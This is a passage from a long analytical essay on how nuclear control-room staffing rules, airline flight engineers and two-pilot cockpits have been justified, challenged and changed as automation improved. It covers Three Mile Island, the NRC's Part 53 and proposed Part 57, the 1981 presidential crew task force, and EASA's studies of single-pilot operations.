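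The minimum crew requirement dates from July 1983. The NRC introduced it in the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident, according to the agency's guidance document *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, three months after the unit entered commercial service.

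| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The main pumps supplying the steam generators stop, and the turbine shuts down automatically |
| 3–8 seconds | Pressure in the reactor rises, a relief valve opens and the reactor trips |
| About 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps automatically start injecting cooling water |
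| About 4½ minutes | Operators shut off one injection pump and throttle the flow from the other |
| 8 minutes | An operator discovers that closed valves have been blocking the backup supply to the steam generators, and opens them |
| 73–100 minutes | Operators stop the four main coolant pumps, which are vibrating because of steam in the water |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew closes a second valve in the relief line, which stops the leak |
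| Nearly 16 hours | The crew restarts a coolant pump and restores steady cooling |

The operators throttled the cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much of it. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they judged it from the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure with a cushion of steam. Their training had stressed that they must not let the tank fill with water, because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the leak was at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the water level in the tank rose while the core was losing coolant.

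The control panel misled them too. A light for the relief valve went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. A supervisor arriving to relieve the shift eventually suspected the valve, but by then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. The containment building held, and the public received very little radiation.

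The Three Mile Island accident is the strongest case in the nuclear record for keeping people away from emergency controls. The automatic system correctly turned on the emergency cooling, and the operators overrode it. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the cooling on.

But the same commission put much of the blame on training, procedures and equipment. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the injection. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been at only 9% of full power, so the core survived. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wanted to warn other plants about the mistake, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island. Because two crews made the same error,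 the cause seems to have been operator training rather than a few bad operators.

### Why the answer was more training

Blocking operators from touching the injection system would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but it might have caused problems in other situations. Injection pumps can start when the reactor doesn't need them, and after a steam generator tube breaks, the crew has to reduce injection at the right moment to stop the leak. People also ended the Three Mile Island accident, by finding the stuck-open valve and restoring cooling.

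The NRC therefore narrowed the operators' discretion instead of removing it. It told plants with similar reactors to keep injecting water until the coolant was safely below its boiling point. Emergency procedures now started from symptoms, such as insufficient cooling, so a crew could protect the core before it knew what had broken. Plants added instruments, improved their control rooms and trained crews on simulators that copied their own panels. They also gave each crew an on-call engineer, called a shift technical advisor, who could question the diagnosis without having to run the controls.

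The case for a larger crew was weaker than the case for the engineer and the new procedures, which dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. The shift at Three Mile Island already had two operators, a foreman and a supervisor, roughly what the 1983 rule requires for one unit. More people with the same training, looking at the same misleading light, might well have reached the same conclusion.

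Removing the operators would also have meant redesigning dozens of reactors that were running or under construction, which would have taken much longer than retraining the crews. The reactors' designers had left certain emergency tasks to people, and each new automatic system would have needed its own proof of safety.

### A small item on the bill

A large reactor's owner also had little to gain from dismissing the crew. A 1,000 MW plant selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $40,000 an hour. If each of the four licensed posts takes six people to fill around the clock, allowing for leave and training, and each person costs $200,000 a year including benefits, the 24 operators cost $4.8 million a year. That is about $550 an hour, or 1.4% of revenue. The staffing and pay figures are assumptions.

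The plant earns $960,000 a day at full output, so the whole crew costs as much each year as five days of lost output. Fuel is a small part of a nuclear plant's costs, and most of its other bills continue during a shutdown, so the savings offset little of the lost revenue. A crew that prevents about five days of outages a year therefore pays for itself, even without counting the cost of accidents. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, enough to pay for the assumed crew for roughly 200 years, without adjusting for inflation.

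Nuclear plants are expensive to staff, but removing the control room operators would save little of that money. A large plant employs hundreds of people in maintenance, security, engineering and other work, and most of them would still be needed if the control room were empty.

It comes out very differently for a microreactor of 5 MW:

| Plant | Revenue per hour | Licensed staff per hour | Share of revenue |
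|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,000 MW reactor at $40 per MWh, crew of four | $40,000 | $548 | 1.4% |
| One 5 MW reactor at $40 per MWh, crew of four | $200 | $548 | 274% |
| One 5 MW reactor at $200 per MWh, crew of four | $1,000 | $548 | 55% |
| Ten 5 MW reactors at $200 per MWh, one shared post | $10,000 | $137 | 1.4% |

The higher price represents a remote site that would otherwise burn diesel. Even at that price, paying a crew of four for each reactor would take more than half the revenue. Companies that want to sell small reactors therefore have a reason to challenge staffing rules that owners of large reactors could easily afford to follow.

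### When the reactor can cool itself

Small reactors also weaken the safety argument for a crew. A 5 MW plant produces about 15 MW of heat at full power but, by the formula above, only about 160 kilowatts one hour after shutdown. Some designs can lose that much heat through the reactor's own walls, and others remove it using gravity or the natural circulation of warm water. Engineers call this passive safety because it doesn't depend on pumps or on anyone starting them. It gives the reactor something close to the safe state that older designs lack.

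Passive safety alone did not change the staffing rules. The two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, are designed to stay cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power. They still have licensed crews under the rules for large plants.

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors in a shared pool, all run from one control room. The staffing table in section 50.54 covered only plants with up to three units, and applying the single-unit crew to each of 12 reactors would have required 48 licensed people on shift. NuScale's analysis of the accidents the plant had to withstand did not rely on operators to act, and the company tested crews on a simulator. The NRC accepted a crew of six, then in 2021 a crew of three, with no separate shift technical advisor.

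The simulator trials are useful evidence about workload, but they can't show how three people would run 12 real reactors for decades. The utilities behind NuScale's first planned US plant, in Idaho, cancelled it in 2023. The approval also applied to only one design. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* notes that the staffing approaches the NRC had considered for small or multi-unit plants would have required exemptions from its older rules.

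### Part 53 and the duties that remain

The NRC announced Part 53, a general alternative to its older licensing rules, on March 25, 2026. It is optional for companies and took effect on April 29, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026). Under Part 53, applicants propose a staffing plan for the NRC to approve instead of following the fixed crew table.

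The rule divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" may need its operators to limit an accident, and it keeps individually licensed operators and senior operators. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not need them for that. To qualify for this second class, a design has to pass all five tests in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

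1. It meets the safety limits without any credited human action.
2. Its risk assessment reaches acceptable results without human action.
3. The designers have not assigned any function required for safety to a credited human action.
4. Its response to accidents relies only on features that credible human errors can't disable, and that don't credibly need someone to step in when equipment fails.
5. It needs no important human action to provide adequate defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

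Passing the fourth test takes much more than removing the operator from the safety calculation. Three Mile Island's injection pumps started automatically but would still have failed, because people could throttle them. A valve that opens by itself and is hard to shut would be more likely to pass.

At a self-reliant plant, anyone whose job may involve the controls is a "generally licensed reactor operator". Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), the rule itself grants the licence, so operators do not apply to the NRC. The owner trains and examines them under NRC-approved programmes and reports their names every year. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

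The rule takes accident mitigation away from these operators but leaves them a long list of other duties. CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) includes most of them:

- They understand plant data, evaluate emergency conditions and shut the reactor down when necessary.
- They send operations and maintenance staff to a problem and direct them.
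- They carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities.
- They keep the plant within its licence, judge whether equipment is fit for use, and control maintenance and radioactive releases.

eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) also requires a generally licensed operator to supervise changes to the core, with no other duties at the time, unless the plant is refuelling while running at power. An operator must also approve any departure from the licence needed in an emergency. But a person is no longer needed to match the plant's output to demand, provided an automatic system can reject unsafe requests.

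eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) requires owners to have enough generally licensed operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with someone responsible at all times. The operators must have access to engineering expertise and be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location". That wording does not require them to be in a control room beside the reactor, and PolicyRisk lists remote operation among the options that Part 53 contemplates. One person might monitor several reactors if the NRC approves the arrangement. Part 53 therefore allows smaller and more distant crews but still requires operators.

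Other parts of the same rule still reflect the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plants must directly indicate whether relief valves are open or closed, and must automatically show when someone has bypassed a safety system.

### The next rule and the argument over relaxation

On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026) sets a simpler main test for an "operator-independent facility" than Part 53's five tests. The facility must need no operator action to keep radiation doses within a limit. An executive order requires the final rule by November 23, 2026.

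| | Existing large plants | Part 53, self-reliant | Proposed Part 57, operator-independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's licence | Individual, from the NRC | General, through the rule | General, through the rule |
| Training programme | NRC oversight or approval | NRC approves | NRC inspects but does not approve |
| Crew size | Fixed minimum | Plan approved by the NRC | Plan approved by the NRC |

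The NRC's proposed Part 57 would drop the medical examination for generally licensed operators. According to the NRC's summary, the proposal permits designs for off-site or autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. The proposal also sets a schedule for counting certain nuclear fuel at sites with no staff present. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to be there.

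Supporters of the new rules think the old ones impose costs without a matching gain in safety. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said Part 53 would help new reactors "to safely move faster from concept to construction" (NRC, 2026). The argument is strong for staffing, because a small reactor that needs no human help in an accident gets little safety from a crew sized for a large one, and the cost of that crew could prevent anyone from building it.

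The objection is that the NRC would rely more on designers' calculations just as it reviews them faster. The clearest public dispute in 2026 concerned a different rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, and that opponents feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. But Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". That loss also matters for control-room staffing, because NRC reviewers decide whether a design can meet safety requirements without relying on operators to act.

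No operating record yet exists to settle the matter. *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* (Kovaleski) describes the third advanced-reactor construction permit of 2026, for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site. The permit review began before Part 53 was final, and the company still needs an operating licence.

In its Part 57 proposal, the NRC doesn't expect generally licensed operators to have any role in safety functions. It would still let them authorise a departure from the licence in an emergency, because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". An operator using that power might be miles away, responsible for several reactors and facing a real emergency for the first time.

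## How airliners lost the flight engineer

In the late 1940s a long-haul airliner could have five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the mid-1980s most new airliners needed only the two pilots. The law sets a minimum crew for an aircraft, as it does for a nuclear control room, but US airlines and their unions could agree to carry more people than the law required. That made the flight engineer much harder to remove than the radio operator or navigator.

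| Post | Main work | What took it over | When the post went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Sending and receiving Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | Mostly by the 1950s |
| Navigator | Working out position from stars, radio signals, speed and heading | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Running the engines, fuel, electrics and cabin pressure | Simpler and automatic systems, electronic engine control and ranked alerts | From most new designs by the 1980s |

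Airlines began using inertial navigation widely with the Boeing 747 in 1970. Sensors measure the aircraft's acceleration, and a computer adds it up over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. The error typically grows by about a mile an hour, which is small enough for an aircraft to cross an ocean and pick up radio beacons on the other side. Pilots only had to enter the route and check it.

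### What the engineer did

After a series of accidents involving large four-engined airliners in 1946 and 1947, pilots asked for more help in the cockpit. In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at takeoff. The airlines objected because two pilots had been doing the same work.

*Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) describes the flight engineer's job at Eastern Air Lines. On piston aircraft, the engineer watched the gauges for early signs of trouble and reported faults to the captain and to mechanics on the ground. He also looked after cylinder temperatures, the ignition and the flaps that let cooling air into the engines. Jets had no cylinders or propellers to manage, and their designers moved the fuel and fire controls to the pilots' panel. If one of a jet's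 four generators failed, the other three could carry the load.

The first American jet airliners still had a separate engineer's panel, but the DC-9, which entered service in 1965, did not. Its designers simplified the systems and put every control within reach of both pilots, so two people could run the aircraft well before cockpits had digital computers.

Computers later made it practical to do the same in larger aircraft. On the Boeing 757 and 767, automatic equipment handled many routine adjustments and switched to backups after a fault. A central display ranked alerts by urgency, starting with red warnings that needed immediate action, then amber cautions, then minor advisories that could wait. It also held back less urgent alerts during takeoff, which reduced the risk of the alarm floods that had overwhelmed operators in process plants.

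With full digital engine control, the pilot sets a thrust lever and a computer works out the fuel flow, keeping the engine within its temperature and speed limits. The system reached airline service in 1984 on a version of the 757. Other 757s and 767s were already flying with two pilots by then, so it made the pilots' work easier but wasn't essential to removing the engineer.

### Two unions and one seat

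By 1958 Eastern Air Lines employed about 600 flight engineers and was waiting for its first jets. The Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA) wanted everyone in the third cockpit seat to hold a mechanic's licence, while the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted them to be qualified pilots. Each union warned that its members wouldn't fly the jets unless Eastern met its demand. President Eisenhower appointed Cole and colleagues to investigate the dispute.

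They found that piston aircraft had been equally safe with either kind of engineer, and that no duty in Eastern's job description required a mechanic's licence. They argued that jet pilots would get more help from someone who could navigate, relieve one of them or land the plane in an emergency. They also pointed out that the Air Force flew the KC-135 tanker, a close relative of the Boeing 707, without a flight engineer. The KC-135 carried a navigator, but it was still good evidence that the engineer's work on a large jet didn't need a separate specialist.

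The board recommended that Eastern pay for its engineers to train as pilots and let them keep their seniority. Those who didn't want to train could stay in jobs on piston and turboprop aircraft, including 170 on the first 40 Lockheed Electras.

Nobody had to accept these terms, and Eastern's engineers went on strike that November. Some airlines avoided choosing between the unions by carrying a third pilot as well as an engineer. The National Mediation Board's *PEB 142 Report* (2025), a copy of an emergency board's findings from the early 1960s, records that TWA's main aim was to remove this "fourth man" without causing either union to strike.

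Pilots gradually took over the flight engineer's job, and at many airlines it became a junior pilot's first position. This gave the pilots' union, ALPA, a reason to defend a post it had once tried to take from the engineers, because removing it would now leave fewer jobs for pilots.

### Three people in a cockpit built for two

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began basing crew size for new aircraft designs on workload instead of weight. It certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) still wanted three, and in 1970 arbitrators required United Airlines to carry three throughout its next contract. Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted three as well.

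Freeze writes in *Aviation's Safeguard*, a later article for ALPA's magazine, that Boeing required the third crew member. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a conflicting chronology, which attributes the larger crews to bargaining and arbitration.

The Boeing 737 flew with two or three crew members in the cockpit, depending on the airline. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha fly with two because Hawaii had light traffic and good weather. In 1973 another arbitrator required three at Wien, in Alaska. Wien's pilots went on strike when it cut the crew to two in 1977, and a presidential board got both sides to accept two in 1979. United kept three-person 737 crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. The Air Line Pilots Association's policy was that every new jet should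 have a third crew member with a separate panel, and Eastern agreed to keep that position on the 757.

### The President's Task Force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on March 2, 1981, and led to a presidential inquiry. President Reagan set up the inquiry three days later and gave it 120 days. He noted that the FAA would normally have handled the question but had no administrator or deputy at the time.

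John McLucas chaired the Task Force. The other members were Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general and former test pilot. None of them worked for an airline, a manufacturer or a union, but McLucas had once headed the FAA, whose decision the Task Force was reviewing.

The Task Force held ten days of hearings, some of them for rebuttals. It heard from the Air Line Pilots Association, the Flight Engineers' International Association, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, several US airlines, Lufthansa and Swissair, and received written comments from Airbus and the international pilots' federation. It also watched crews at work on dozens of flights. Pilots tended to favour whichever crew size they were used to.

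ALPA argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, handle distractions and take on work when something failed. The manufacturers replied that automation had removed much of that work and that a bored third person could become a distraction. The Allied Pilots Association, which represented pilots at American Airlines, took a middle position and asked whether two people in a cockpit designed for two could do the job as well as a larger crew. Pilots at American had disagreed with ALPA's approach before. *APA History* says that in 1958 their chairman complained about the "mess" ALPA's crew policies were creating.

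### What the accident record could support

McLucas and colleagues compiled a list of 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or contributing factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
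| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look much safer in the first row, but turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s account for most of that gap. In the last row, three-person crews look safer. The rates imply that the average flight lasted about 55 minutes with a two-person crew and 1 hour 49 minutes with a three-person crew. Most accidents happen near airports, so departures are a better basis for comparison than flight hours, but the result depends on that choice.

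The Task Force's data also included too few accidents to detect a moderate difference between two- and three-person crews. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two people and 51 with three. A rough 95% confidence interval for the two-person rate per departure is about 0.5 to 1.4 times the three-person rate. A study would need more than a billion departures with each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise from a rate of 1.5 accidents per million departures. The Task Force had about 45 million departures in total.

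The types of aircraft differed too. The three-person group included large long-range jets and older 707s and DC-8s, while the two-person group consisted mainly of DC-9s and 737s. The fairest comparison was between 737s flown by two people and 737s flown by three, but it showed no statistically significant difference, and the airlines using two-person crews flew in different conditions from those using three.

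Other records were just as hard to interpret. Reported near-collisions were more frequent per departure with three-person crews (25.2 per million departures, against 15.1 with two-person crews), but nearly equal per flight hour. In a separate set of voluntary reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. Among near-collisions in which three-person crews reported seeing the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases. That suggests the third crew member helped, but voluntary reports can't show how often this prevented a collision.

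The Task Force rejected Boeing's claim that the record proved two-person crews were safer. It found the safety records statistically indistinguishable, which the data support. It then judged two-person crews "at least as safe", which those data alone could not establish.

### Measuring the work

The Task Force also relied on workload tests. McDonnell Douglas listed the tasks in each part of a flight and compared the time they took with the time available:

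workload = time needed ÷ time available

ALPA objected that averages could hide short periods of overload. Suppose a crew has 20 seconds of work in one minute, 25 in the next and 57 in the third. The average workload is 57%, but in the last minute it reaches 95%, leaving almost no time for anything unexpected. The method also counted physical tasks but not mental effort.

Pilots from the FAA and McDonnell Douglas flew the DC-9-80 on simulated airline schedules. They flew for three days in a row, by day and night, in busy airspace and with duty hours near the legal limit. They also dealt with equipment failures and a simulated incapacitated pilot. The evaluators unanimously judged that a crew of two was enough. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) read the logs from these flights and found numerous errors, even though the workload had never become high.

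ALPA wanted two-person and three-person crews to fly the same difficult flights in a simulator. The Task Force replied that differences in training, procedures and personality would outweigh any effect of crew size. The objection was reasonable, but without the experiment, nobody had directly measured what a third person would add.

The evidence on monitoring was also limited. In a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of the flights had a third crew member, who warned the pilot of a deviation in only two. However, the study could not count flights on which a warning prevented an accident. The Task Force found 59 cases of incapacitation in ten years, 49 of them with three-person crews, and no fatal accident linked to a known case in the US operations it examined.

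### The verdict and the late change to the 767

On July 2, 1981, the Task Force unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the FAA had certified it properly and that safety did not justify adding a third. The 757, 767 and Airbus A310 had yet to complete certification, and the Task Force said only that their designs "potentially" could be safe with two.

By the end of 1978, Boeing was planning three different flight decks for the 767. When the Task Force reported, the company expected to certify a three-person version in July 1982 and a two-person version in February 1983. *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy (1981)*, an engineering paper from August of that year, still described both versions. The two shared three-quarters of the replaceable electronic units in the flight management system, which probably made the late change easier.

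Boeing then made the two-person cockpit standard and converted aircraft that it had started building with an engineer's panel. United put the 767 into service with two pilots in September 1982. Ansett, an Australian airline, still had its 767s built with an engineer's position to satisfy its unions.

Removing the flight engineer saved enough to justify changing aircraft already in production. If an aircraft flies 3,500 hours a year and each engineer flies 700, the airline needs five engineers per aircraft. At an assumed cost of $60,000 a year per engineer, an airline with 100 aircraft would save $30 million a year.

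### Why the union's acceptance mattered

Certification alone could not guarantee that saving, because ALPA could have kept demanding a third person in each contract, as it had after the FAA certified the 737 for a crew of two. Freeze, arguing against single-pilot airliners, writes that the union agreed to two-person crews only after rigorous testing had shown they were safe.

The inquiry made it easier for ALPA to accept the change. The Task Force said both sides were sincerely concerned about safety, and it backed several of the union's requests, including collision-avoidance equipment and a role for airline pilots in certification. The 1958 board had to decide which union's members were better suited to one seat, so almost any answer would have threatened somebody's job. In 1981, by contrast, airlines could keep engineers on existing three-person aircraft, and some US airlines flew those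 aircraft into the 2000s.

ALPA was also in a weak position. By 1980, jets with two-person cockpit crews accounted for 42% of scheduled US airline passenger departures, and after deregulation in 1978, airlines with smaller crews could compete more freely. The inquiry probably helped settle the dispute, but the union might have had to give way even without it.

### The record since 1981

Later two-pilot jets have crashed much less often per flight than early jets with three-person crews. They also have more reliable engines, better warnings of terrain and other aircraft, and crews with better simulator training. Many older jets spent their last years with cargo airlines or in countries with weaker safety oversight. Comparing crash rates therefore can't separate the effect of crew size from the effects of newer technology, better training and different airlines.

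Comparing versions of the same aircraft removes some of these differences. Boeing introduced the two-pilot 747-400 in 1989, after nearly two decades of 747s with flight engineers, but it also changed the engines and instruments. FedEx later converted some of its three-person DC-10 freighters into two-pilot MD-10s. These kept the same basic airframe and engines, so the comparison is fairer, but the fleet was far too small to reveal a modest change in crash risk.

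## Why airliners still carry two pilots

After airliners dropped the flight engineer, they still carried two pilots. Aircraft makers have since proposed two ways to fly with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum crew operations, both pilots are at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one can sleep during cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft carries only one pilot.

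Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to allow flights in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. Travel Tomorrow, a news site, reported that such flights could begin as soon as 2027 or 2028. But in June 2025 EASA published research concluding that nobody could yet show these flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls.

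### What each plan would save

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can fly while the others rest. Under US rules, a crew of two can fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. A crew of three can fly for 13 hours and a crew of four for 17. An 11-hour flight therefore needs three pilots. If the rules allowed one pilot to fly alone in cruise, two might be enough.

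Suppose a long-haul aircraft flies 4,800 hours a year and each pilot flies 800, so filling one seat takes six pilots. If each pilot costs $250,000 a year, dropping the third pilot from each flight would save $1.5 million a year per aircraft, or $75 million for a fleet of 50.

But the airline gets that money only if regulators also let two pilots work the longer shift. In one of the studies EASA commissioned, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no sign that the duty limits would change, so they expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training.

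Single-pilot operations could also save airlines a pilot's salary on short flights, which already carry only two pilots and so gain nothing from extended minimum crew operations. The saving on long flights is less clear, because a lone pilot also has to sleep.

### What the European study tested

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research into whether one pilot in cruise could offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning one at least as high as with two. Rutten and colleagues compared one pilot with two in 25 situations, from a routine handover to a hijacking, using published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The first experiment, in an A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the second, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and equipment failures.

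European airlines already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during cruise, followed by 20 minutes to recover. In the experiments, one pilot was alone for much longer, up to two and a half hours, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and hear a briefing.

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague in the next seat would probably notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect these problems as well as a person. Eye-tracking cameras might work poorly with sunglasses or in changing light, and a system that monitors for unusual inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could check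 every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs.

Waking the resting pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two. Earlier research found that grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can impair people for up to 35 minutes. Crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said it was hard to start working as a team again. In the A350 simulator, most participants had trouble following a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, especially if that pilot was the captain.

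The lone pilot also had nobody to check decisions. One pilot handling a medical emergency in the cabin chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. This is a single case, but a second pilot is there to catch this kind of error. Workload varied a lot between crews. It became high for some pilots during a complex failure, and those who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had an easier time.

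Other hazards came from having the second pilot in bed:

- If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.
- The pilot flying can't leave for the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned solo period.
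- An attacker in the cabin could stop the resting pilot from reaching the cockpit.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that they could not demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, partly because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot. The study is therefore good evidence that the case for one pilot is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous single-pilot flights would be.

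### What EASA wants from a new cockpit

EASA accepted the finding for current cockpits but left open the possibility that a "smart cockpit" could change it. Such a cockpit would need to reduce the pilot's workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and deal with security threats. The study's more detailed requirements include an autopilot that keeps working after system failures, an automatic emergency descent and some substitute for cross-checking.

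EASA also wants manufacturers to prove these systems on ordinary flights with two pilots first. This order is sensible because the second pilot protects passengers while engineers measure how often an alertness monitor gives false alarms or misses a sleeping pilot. It also gives airlines a reason to buy the equipment before anyone has agreed to smaller crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA added the question of new crew rules to this work instead of starting a separate rulemaking process.

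Flying alone from takeoff to landing requires far more, because near the ground a machine would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly and take over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) points out that the aircraft would in practice need to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, the job Bainbridge thought people were worst prepared to do.

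A pilot on the ground could help, but the flight would then depend on a secure and reliable radio link. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would complicate communication without any clear benefit over today's crew. Sharing one ground pilot among several flights would be cheaper, but that pilot could be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

### The one per cent rule

Aviation doctors have a rule of thumb for how much medical risk a second pilot makes acceptable. The "one per cent rule", for which the single-pilot report cites a 2004 paper by Mitchell and Evans, limits a pilot's chance of incapacitation to 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about one chance in a million per hour. The usual calculation then assumes that only a tenth of flight time is critical, mainly around takeoff and landing, and that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft one time in a hundred:

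(0.01 ÷ 8,760) × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 fatal accidents per billion flight hours

Without a second pilot, both of the last two factors change. Nobody is there to recover the aircraft, and incapacitation in cruise is no longer harmless, because someone still has to land. If an automatic system takes over instead, its chance of failure applies to the whole flight:

| Who or what takes over | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours |
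|---|---|
| Second pilot, failing 1 time in 100 in critical phases | 1.1 |
| Nobody | 1,140 |
| Automatic system, failing 1 time in 100 | 11 |
| Automatic system, failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1.1 |

So an automatic system would have to be ten times as reliable as the second pilot is assumed to be under the rule. Its job would include noticing the problem, choosing an airport and landing in whatever weather is there.

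These figures are for a pilot at the medical limit, and most pilots are healthier. The real rate is uncertain. The single-pilot report gives 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, while its companion report puts sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. A lower rate would reduce every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the automatic system would still need the same reliability to match a second pilot.

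Experience with small aircraft also supports keeping a second pilot. US accident data for the 1980s included 32 incapacitations on charter and other on-demand flights, with 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. The charter aircraft lacked modern emergency automation, so the comparison is better evidence of a second pilot's value than of the risk of a new single-pilot design.

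The calculation is much more favourable for extended minimum crew operations. If the lone pilot collapses in cruise, the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while the other pilot wakes up. Subtle impairment is a bigger worry. In the European survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than a thousand times the rate in the one per cent rule. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably included ordinary tiredness, so the figure is rough. But tiredness is also harder for a machine to detect than unconsciousness, because a tired pilot may still be pressing buttons.

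### Why the proof is so difficult

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show from experience that a new system causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours. With no accidents at all, the flying needed for 95% confidence is about:

3 ÷ 0.000000001 = 3 billion hours

The world's airlines made about 31 million flights in 2022. If the average flight lasted two and a half hours, airlines would need nearly 40 years at that rate to fly 3 billion hours. The 1981 Task Force on crew size also had too few accidents to study, even though accidents were more common then.

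Manufacturers therefore have to build the case from separate tests of how often each component fails, how quickly a monitor detects a sleeping pilot and how crews behave in simulators. These tests can miss a failure that nobody thought to test, or one that disables several safeguards together. For example, when someone working alone checks their own decisions, the same misunderstanding can spoil both the decision and the check.

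The burden of proof also falls on whoever wants to remove a pilot. They have to show that the result would be no less safe, so airlines don't have to prove that two pilots are safer than one with the best possible automation. This could delay a real improvement, but the opposite rule would let airlines carry passengers with one pilot before anyone had shown that it was as safe.

### The case for fewer pilots

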